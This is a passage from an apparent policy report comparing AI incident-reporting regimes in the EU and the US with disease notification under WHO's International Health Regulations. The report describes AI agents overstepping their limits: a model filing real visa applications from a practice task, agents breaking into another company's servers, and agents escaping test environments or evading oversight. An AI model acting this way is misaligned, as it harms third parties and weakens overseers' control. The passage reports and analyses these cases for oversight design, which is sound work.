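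Outsiders can already supply some information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public can also use a complaints tool, but it does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers and the developer failed to report it, the company could not use that tool to complain about the failure.

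## United States federal plans for a national receiving office

For about a year, the United States had a federal office that received reports from AI developers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to send it "vital information", including safety test results, before releasing a model to the public. President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for the reports. Commerce based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president order companies to put defence contracts first.

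Commerce also proposed a rule for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. The rule would have required them to report on foreign customers who used their services to train AI, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). This would have given Commerce some information that did not come from the developers.

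Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. Commerce declined to say which companies had to report, so outsiders could not tell whether any had failed to do so. MPost's *Anthropic Submits Recommendations To OSTP For US AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that President Trump later rescinded the order, which removed the requirement for developers to report. The cloud rule appears never to have taken effect. A president can create a reporting duty quickly by executive order, but a successor can revoke it as easily.

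### The office in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want Congress to put a receiving office into law. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. This official would receive:

- incident reports from any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has begun to, and from members of the public
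- a summary every three months of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models
- an annual registration from each large developer, naming its main owners and a person to contact
- an annual outside audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety framework
- reports from private verifiers on the very largest developers, at least every six months

The first two items closely follow California's SB 53. But a developer that wanted a different schedule for its risk summaries would need the Under Secretary's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell Cal OES.

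The bill also differs in defining a large developer as one that took in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that took in $60 million and spent $2 billion would count, although it would be far below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, including the one for training compute, but could not lower them, even as training becomes more efficient.

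The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer. As in California, the bill sets no criteria or deadline for the review. It lets the Under Secretary require more information by regulation, so developers might have to attach their logs. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, but the bill does not provide for sending them to other countries.

A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day the violation continued would count as a new one. If it hid an incident for 100 days after the deadline, it could owe up to $100 million. Unlike California's penalties, these would also apply to small developers.

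If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 30 June, to open the reporting channel and issue three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing rules for verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model or framework needs a new disclosure. Large developers would have to register and publish their frameworks by 1 January 2028. The largest would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable verifier being licensed, but the bill sets no date for that.

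### Reporting thefts and loss of control before anyone is hurt

The FRONTIER Act uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but removes the injury condition from two of them. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

The change matters most for theft. If foreign spies copied a model's weights, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Under SB 53 it might never have to, because any injuries might come years later or be impossible to trace to the theft. But the bill, read literally, would also require reports of trivial "unauthorized access", such as an engineer opening a folder of weights with a permission that expired the day before.

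Like SB 53, the bill does not define "loss of control". The omission matters more in this bill, which lacks the injury condition. The invented Company A would have to report its model's four stray orders if the term covers any model that acts outside its limits, but not if it covers only a model that nobody can stop, because the company's engineers could have switched the model off at any time. The Under Secretary could set the format and procedures for reports but would have no clear power to define the term.

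California officials found that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The federal wording would make such a case much harder to exclude.

The other two kinds of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, keep SB 53's high thresholds. A near miss that involved neither deception nor loss of control would go unreported.

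The most urgent incidents might bypass the new office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill makes this an exception to the 72-hour rule, so a developer could argue that it did not also have to tell the Under Secretary.

### Licensed verifiers

The Under Secretary would get most information about the largest developers from independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, see the developer's systems and question its staff. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first.

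Cal OES has no comparable access to developers' records. Suppose Company A is large enough to need a verifier and decides that its four orders do not qualify as an incident. The verifier could find the orders in the logs and describe them as a monitoring failure. The Under Secretary could then ask for the verifier's supporting materials or order another assessment. But the bill does not expressly require verifiers to look for unreported incidents, and smaller developers would not have a verifier.

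Verifiers would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this standard depends on expected benefits, two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model if, for example, one expects it to speed up medical research more than the other does. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate.

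### Emergency orders

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide the case by 10 April.
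3. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days, so the Secretary would have five days to replace it with a final order.
4. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of imminent risk.

Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison. But an order requires a risk that is "present or impending" and on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Company A's four orders would fall far short of these conditions.

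Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The bill would also let only the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary decided not to act, no other federal body, including the president, could do so on that ground.

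### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a narrower bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department decide which models are capable enough to threaten national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it.

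Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what they would have to report:

- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist being shut down
- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
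- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

Several of these are capabilities rather than events. If a test showed that a model could plan an attack on a power grid, the developer would have to report it even though nothing had gone wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a finding would appear only in the periodic risk summaries.

The Commerce Department would need to know what a model can do before designating the model, and developers run most of the tests that would show this. A company that did little testing might avoid designation and also have little to report.

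The bill would also require Commerce to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious cases within 48 hours. If a developer took the full seven days it has to report, Congress could learn of a self-improving model about nine days after the developer did. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive only anonymised annual figures on incidents and a copy of any emergency order.

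| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | White House statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 23 July | 25 June | 9 October |
| Who reports | Developers that pass 10²⁶ training operations | Developers of models that Commerce designates | All AI developers |
| Deadline | 72 hours | Seven days | Immediately |
| Recipient | Under Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Not yet settled |
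| What the recipient must do | Review each report | Tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours | Nothing specified |

### The visa forms and the White House statement

The White House moved faster than Congress after an Anthropic model left its practice form and filed visa applications on the real State Department website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Aydogan reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September, about four months after the first application, and told the department on 8 October.

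The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It described disclosure as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force, which Trump had set up days earlier. He also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone affected and with the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

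The statement probably has little legal force of its own. It named no penalties, and press accounts mention no law that gives the task force power to impose a reporting duty. In 2024, by contrast, Commerce could cite the Defense Production Act. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement the task force's first "action", with the word in quotation marks. Agencies can still use existing laws against a company whose model causes harm, but that is different from punishing it for failing to file a report.

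Had the statement come earlier, it would have mattered mainly in the days between Anthropic's discovery of the applications and 8 October.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises as ten practices for training and testing AI agents.

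The guidance fits the visa incident better than either bill's wording does. In a control incident the AI is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident somebody attacks a computer system. If an outsider made the model misbehave by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies would not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions, which would probably cover Company A's orders. They also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

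Hoefer explains that companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause before restarting the system. They may then share what they learned with all three agencies. A mandatory system could adopt much of this, but it would need a designated lead agency.

### From warnings to protection

At a meeting on 12 November, task force officials asked agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes this as a shift from the administration's earlier willingness to punish companies for unsafe products.

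According to the official account in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the protection was for critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks. Both accounts could be true, since an attack by an AI agent involves a developer and a victim.

Limiting liability is easier to defend for victims than for developers. A power company that reports a break-in did not build the agent that attacked it, whereas a developer may have caused the incident by running a careless test. A general limit on liability could therefore also protect careless developers. Takáts suggested a similar limit for banks, but only for those with a good reporting record. The government could likewise protect only developers that report promptly and hand over their logs.

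### Where the proposals stand

None of this had produced a federal reporting law by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that he and Trahan split into 11 parts, and its first version had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

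Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan's main changes concern which state laws the bill would override. The July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to report incidents, disclose catastrophic risks or submit to audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Cal OES would probably stop receiving incident reports, since only state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal ones. Trahan's new version would override only state laws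 that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

Moran's bill does not appear to have advanced since June. He now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to informally investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on them. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published a plan that includes mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted before the election that she could chair the committee again if Democrats won.

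The reporting process Michael is designing was still in development in November. On 4 November he promised that "in the next week or two" the task force would list every law that applies to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The task force does not seem to have published that list by early December. Michael argued that without a framework people could trust, members of Congress might write a law that "could kill the industry".

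### Who should screen the developers

Washington has not agreed on whether a government office, an industry body or private verifiers should do the screening.

A government office could act on what it found and use classified information. Commerce also has some experience with AI, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the original draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. Cantwell would have NIST, also part of Commerce, write the safety standards and have government and independent experts test the models.

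The main worry about a government office is political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or withhold an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary also makes decisions about chip exports, in which AI companies and their suppliers have a large financial interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The inquiry may find nothing, but a screening unit needs companies and the public to trust its independence before an emergency.

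Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Such a body could pay salaries close to those at AI companies, which would help it recruit from the few people who can interpret the logs of an advanced agent. But the companies it screened would also pay for it, and they could press for weaker criteria or a smaller budget. A compulsory fee set by law would reduce this problem, since no company could withhold its share after an unfavourable decision.

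Several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September that will test a weaker form of self-regulation. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are complying. The accord does not create an office to receive incident reports.

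Fathom argues for private verifiers because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom has promoted this model for years, so it is not a neutral judge of it.

Competition could also lower standards, because developers would choose their own verifiers. If six developers were split equally among three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients. Losing one without replacing it would halve its client base, so it would have a strong reason not to upset either. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, and an annual government review would look for threats to that independence. But the Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic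 harm, so the possible loss of a licence would be their main reason to be strict.

The screener may want to keep some criteria secret. A published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could show a malicious user what to ask, and a developer could train its model to pass the test without making the model safer. But secret criteria also make arbitrary decisions easier. If the screener restricted one company's model and cleared a similar one from a rival, neither the company nor the public could tell whether the models differed or the rival had better political connections. One compromise comes from European passenger screening, where the criteria can stay secret at first but judges must be able to examine them if somebody sues.

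The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary little reason to publish methods for judging imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary publishes them, Commerce must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding required for a final emergency order. Otherwise, the order needs only a written statement of facts and reasons. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to publish at least the general method, with any dangerous details in a classified annex that a court could read.

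## Telling other states: disease notification and the AI channels so far

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's law would require anyone to tell a foreign government that an American model had broken into a computer there. For almost twenty years, governments have had a similar duty to report disease outbreaks. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 countries, require each government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events on its territory that may become an international emergency.

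The current International Health Regulations date from 2005 and took effect in June 2007. They cover any threat to human health, whatever its origin. The previous version applied to only three diseases, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. By December 2011, WHO's secure website listed 24 events that the United States had reported. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, they included Lassa fever, a contaminated blood thinner and an oil spill.

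### From a local report to WHO

Each country designates a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office gathers information from hospitals, laboratories and other parts of government, and sends the country's notifications to WHO. It resembles a screening unit, except that it reports on events in its own country rather than on a company.

*IHR Brief 2* explains that national authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and that the country then has 24 hours to notify WHO. The 24 hours start when the assessment is complete, not at the first case, so a government doesn't break this limit if its doctors take three weeks to recognise an outbreak.

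The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists the details a notification should include: laboratory results, the source of the risk, the number of cases and deaths, conditions that affect the spread, and the measures the country has taken.

### Four diseases and four questions

The criteria are in Annex 2 of the Regulations, a one-page flowchart reproduced in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For a second group, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They use the same questions for any other event that might matter internationally:

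1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO. If not, officials wait and reassess the event when they know more.

Suppose a factory's cheese gives 40 people a mild and familiar stomach infection, and the factory has already shipped the same batch to three countries. The government has to report the event, even though it is neither serious nor unusual, because the cheese may make people ill abroad and the importing countries may ban it.

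The fourth question is how other governments will react. An official who expects them to ban the country's exports must count that as a reason to notify, though the trade minister may see it as a reason to keep quiet.

### Do officials reach the same answer?

WHO commissioned a test of how consistently countries apply Annex 2. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten short fictional cases to 193 focal points in late 2009, and 142 answered. For each case the officials answered the four questions and said whether they would notify WHO. Seven public health experts judged the same cases, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

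In the typical case, 78% of the focal points agreed. Median agreement was 80% on the six cases that most of them clearly considered notifiable and 55% on the other four. If everyone outside the majority gave the opposite answer, two countries picked at random would agree about 66% of the time on a case with 78% agreement (0.78² + 0.22²), and about half the time on one with 55%.

Officials mostly erred on the side of reporting. The typical focal point recognised four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but ruled out only two of the four that the experts would not have reported.

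The officials agreed on questions that common sense could settle, such as whether heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious, but disagreed when a word in the question needed a threshold. One case described a moderate rise in dengue fever, and Annex 2 doesn't define how large a rise must be to count as "serious". Another described a hospital infection that had become resistant to every drug. Most officials thought this was serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unexpected, given that drug resistance has been growing for years. The seven experts also disagreed at times, with fewer than five giving the same answer on nine of the 36 individual questions.

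A rule for AI would have the same difficulty with the word "unusual". Everybody will call the first escape of an agent from its test environment unusual, but by the tenth, an official could argue that escapes are now normal, even though they may have become more dangerous.

About 64% of the focal points broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, typically by answering yes to two questions and then deciding not to notify. This improved their answers. If they had applied the rule mechanically, the typical focal point would have cleared only one of the four harmless events instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones.

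*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the rule itself on 175 disease events from past decades. One investigator applied the rule strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

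| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 says notify | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2 says do not notify | 2 | 49 |

The rule flagged 96% of the events that mattered but cleared only 38% of the others. Of the flagged events, 35% mattered, a far higher share than in the invented example of airline smugglers, because about one in four events in this sample mattered. If only one in 100 had, the share would have dropped to about 1.5%. Criteria this loose would therefore suit an AI unit only if developers investigated incidents before reporting them.

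The investigator's answers again matched the later verdict least often on "serious" (50%) and "unusual" (58%), compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues still prefer false alarms to missing a real emergency, at least while countries send WHO few notifications.

Both studies asked focal points about fictitious cases, so they leave out the harm that a real report can do to a country, such as bans on its exports. Haustein and colleagues mention a WHO audit which found that, in practice, focal points were not yet a major source of early information, and they doubt that Annex 2 is the reason.

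### The host state's conflict

The government of the country where an outbreak starts has the patients, the samples and the hospital records. Its country also bears most of the cost of announcing the outbreak, since other countries may ban its goods or tell their citizens to stay away. The warning mainly benefits those other countries.

In late 2019, Packer, Halabi and colleagues asked 121 National Focal Points what affects how promptly they notify WHO (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 2021).

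| Factor | Share of focal points |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty about how to report | 53% |
| Confidentiality of the report | 45% |
| No authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |

Only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One explained that the infected people had already gone home and could not be traced, another that officials had applied Annex 2 too late, and a third wrote "maybe fear of its impact". WHO had commissioned the survey and its regional offices had announced it, so some focal points may have preferred not to admit to such a decision.

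Much of the delay comes from internal clearance. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 focal points for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012) and found that 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. If three offices took ten hours each, one after another, the notification would miss the 24-hour limit by six hours even if nobody tried to hide anything. Nearly nine in ten focal points called the limit reasonable, yet in the later survey 28% said they usually took between 48 and 72 hours.

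Even a well-organised country may require political approval for disease notifications. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol for the British focal point, requires the health ministry to sign off every notification, even one about a confirmed case of smallpox. This gives ministers time to prepare for the consequences, but it also allows the people who will have to answer for the trade losses to delay the notification.

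A simple calculation shows when silence is tempting. Let *D* be what disclosure costs the host state, *p* the chance that the truth comes out anyway, and *T* the extra damage from being caught, such as lost trust. A government that cares only about its own losses will disclose if

*D* < *p* × (*D* + *T*).

Suppose disclosure costs $100 million. If the truth has an 80% chance of coming out anyway, the government will disclose if being caught would add more than $25 million to that cost. If the chance is 10%, being caught would have to add more than $900 million. The formula leaves out the help a country may get by disclosing, which can be substantial. About 70% of the focal points that had notified WHO of an event said WHO's support was mostly or completely adequate.

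For AI, *p* is probably lower. Sick travellers turn up in other countries' hospitals, but an incident inside a developer's test environment may leave no trace elsewhere. When an agent breaks into a foreign system, the victim may see the intrusion without knowing that an AI was responsible, as with the false tip in Philadelphia. *D* may also be higher, because the developer may be one of the host state's most valuable companies and an honest account could show a rival government what the developer's models can do.

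The host state also has to learn of an incident before it can tell other states. If developers reported 70% of the incidents they should, and host states passed on 70% of those, other states would learn of only 49%.

The EU partly avoids this problem because foreign developers report directly to Brussels. A small country could copy the rule, but a developer might leave a small market rather than comply.

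### What WHO can do about a silent government

The Regulations let WHO use other sources, such as news reports, without waiting for the host state to notify it, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The British focal point must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Other governments must also tell WHO, as far as practicable, about risks they notice abroad, for example when a sick traveller arrives. Both routes make it more likely that WHO will learn of a risk the host state has not reported.

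WHO then offers to help the host state assess the event. If the host state refuses, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The host state also cannot block the declaration of an emergency. If it still disagrees with WHO's director-general after 48 hours, the question goes to a committee of experts. The state may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting.

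Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the changes, several of which bear on notification:

- When a host state refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows. Previously it "may" have done so.
- A government "should" keep WHO informed about events that it cannot yet assess for lack of information. This was also a "may".
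- Each country must have a National IHR Authority to coordinate the way it carries out the Regulations. This could help focal points that other ministries ignore, since only 55% of those in the 2019 survey thought that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to contact them.
- WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alarm for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

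The amendments kept the 24-hour limit and added no penalty for missing it. A new committee of all the member countries will oversee how they carry out the Regulations, but it can only advise and must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. Governments might report less if they feared punishment, as employees do, but without a penalty, *T* consists almost entirely of lost trust.

WHO generally does not share a notification with other governments until certain conditions are met, one of which is that it has declared an emergency. It runs a secure website for the focal points, but it listed only 56 of the 273 events it followed between January 2013 and February 2014 there, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*. Keeping notifications confidential makes it easier for a government to report before the facts are certain, though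 nearly half the focal points still worried about confidentiality.

### What exists between states for AI

No international body has a comparable role for AI, though several arrangements cover parts of it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well prepared 24 countries were at the end of August 2026. The countries include the United States, China, South Korea, Egypt and Ethiopia. The project's leaders came from Beijing and the University of Cambridge.

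Six of the 24 countries had "relatively stable" arrangements for reporting AI incidents, meaning an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of at least one incident that officials had received or handled. Wei and Heim had already counted China and South Korea among the few jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, although China's mandate concerns illegal content. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026.

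The figure of six may be too high or too low. The assessment credits France, Germany and Italy with EU law, so a single regulation can supply the legal duty for three countries. State laws can also count, so California's could help the United States, which has no federal duty. However, the assessment relied on public documents and recorded a "no" wherever it found nothing, so a confidential channel would also be recorded as a "no".

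Seven countries had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about AI risks across borders. But a country could qualify by joining one multinational exercise with an AI scenario and issuing one piece of joint guidance, even if it had never told another government about a real incident.

On 25 September 2026, just after the assessment ended, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The announcement followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Most frontier developers are based in one of the two countries, so the channel could carry the most important warnings. But it will help little unless both governments agree on which incidents to report and how quickly. They also have more to lose by being frank with each other than almost any other pair of states. Other governments would still depend on the US or China to warn them.

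The national AI institutes have their own network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together and published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. The network does not appear to require members to tell one another about incidents. The joint testing could still make notification easier, because two institutes that have run the same tests are more likely to mean the same thing by a "dangerous" model.

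In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe AI. A statement from a concurrent conference there called for early-warning systems and international crisis management. If the new organisation took on the role for AI that WHO has for disease, it would need the trust of the countries where the developers are based, and any major host state that did not join would leave a large gap.

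The World Internet Conference also suggests practical steps that don't require a treaty. Countries could name specialist contact points, agree on when to escalate a case and how fast to respond, and use the same basic fields in their incident reports. They could then run joint exercises, like the multinational one WHO held in April 2026 to test how information moves during an outbreak. An exercise would quickly show whether contact points can be reached at night, but it would be a much weaker test of whether a government would report an incident if its own leading company were at fault.

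Disease notification also suggests that the AI contact point will need information from other parts of its own government. Among the focal points that Anema and colleagues surveyed, 95% had access to data on new types of influenza, but only 34% had it for bioterrorist attacks and 29% for radioactive spills. The focal point is usually in the health ministry, and other ministries keep their own data. An AI contact point in a technology ministry might similarly know a lot about models but get little information from the intelligence services or the power grid.

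### How much to tell another state

A government that decides to warn another must also decide how much to say. Suppose the supplier in the Company A case is Canadian, and American officials discover that the password the model used works in every copy of the supplier's ordering software, including those in Canadian hospitals. The officials could send three kinds of message.

| Level | What the message contains |
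|---|---|
| Bare alert | An American AI agent entered a Canadian company's system, and more information will follow |
| Classification | Unauthorised access by an agent under test, nobody hurt, now contained, cause may affect other organisations |
| Technical detail | The password, the name and version of the software, and the log of what the model did |

Officials can send a bare alert quickly, before they understand the incident. It also reveals little secret information, so a nervous host state has less reason to withhold it. The other government can then at least ask questions and put people on standby. But with only that alert, the Canadian officials could not tell the hospitals what to do. If such alerts came every week, the officials would soon stop reacting, which is the crying-wolf problem that Takáts described.

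A classification helps the receiving state decide which cases to deal with first and lets officials compare incidents from different countries. It also suits a fixed trigger, such as a rule that every case of unauthorised access abroad goes to the affected country within a day. Its weakness is that it depends on the judgement of whoever does the classifying. The focal points split almost evenly on the harder disease cases even when nothing was at stake, and a host state with something to lose could settle every doubt in its own favour. One remedy is to send the answer to each question along with the overall verdict. If the Americans answered "no" to "serious" and "yes" to "may affect other organisations", Canada could disregard the verdict and act on the second answer.

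Only technical detail would let the hospitals fix the fault themselves. It also lets the receiving state check the host state's account, and the receiving state's experts may notice something the first investigators missed. Sharing such detail is normal in disease control, where countries are expected to send laboratory results with a notification.

The objections to sharing this much are strong. Anyone who obtained the message could enter the hospitals' ordering systems until the hospitals changed the password. Other incidents could stay dangerous for longer. A developer may need months to repair a model whose safeguards somebody has learned to defeat, and no software update can neutralize instructions a model has given for making a pathogen. The details may also reveal how an intelligence agency learned of the incident. Developers will worry about their trade secrets, particularly if the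 receiving state has a competing AI industry.

A government can sometimes tell another country how to fix a flaw without describing the flaw itself. The United States could ask Canada to have every hospital change its passwords for the ordering software, without mentioning that the same password works at all of them. An attacker who saw the request could guess roughly where to look, but would learn less than from a description of the flaw. When the other country needs to find out whether it has been affected, the host state can send the dates of the activity and the network addresses the agent used. Canadian hospitals could search their records for those without learning how the agent got in.

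The remaining detail could go to a few named officials under a consent rule like the Egmont Group's. The two governments would need to agree beforehand who may warn the hospitals if the sender does not reply in time.

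## Tests of fixed criteria on AI incidents

A government has to decide whether to tell another state about an AI incident before it decides how much to say. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for the first decision, so they wrote eight and applied them to ten documented incidents. Five of the six authors worked in a research programme of Arcadia Impact, and the sixth is from The Future Society, a policy non-profit.

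### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The team started with 27 candidate criteria from AI law, incident databases and fields such as health, finance and aviation. An assessor takes the surviving eight in this order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor also records how certain the answer is.
2. Is the incident in scope? Governments disagree about military and national security uses, so this step makes them state what they leave out.
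3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? The examples are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, and a model that has evaded its developer's control.
4. Is it part of a pattern? Incidents within a set period may share a technical cause such as a dataset, a behaviour that appears in several models, or a context such as the same attacker.
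5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is that harm on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders, and do countries need each other's help to contain it?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country affected?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The assessment can end in an escalation, which mobilises an international response, an alert, which passes on information or offers help, or a discard, which leaves the matter to national authorities. A "no" at the first step ends the assessment, and so does a "yes" at the third. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the third step comes early because there is little time to intervene and nobody sees the whole course of such an incident.

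Under the framework, an assessor who doesn't yet know whether a harm can be undone provisionally treats it as severe. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that a government can downgrade a case later but cannot recover a lost option. Recovery can also be partial. If somebody poisons a model's training data, the developer may block the source quickly but still has to retrain the model, and people who believed the model's false answers may go on believing them.

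The rejected criteria include the incident's novelty and the intent behind it. Officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and the disease rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Dropping novelty was probably wise, since "unusual" was one of the words that assessors of disease events disagreed about most.

### An espionage campaign and an open database

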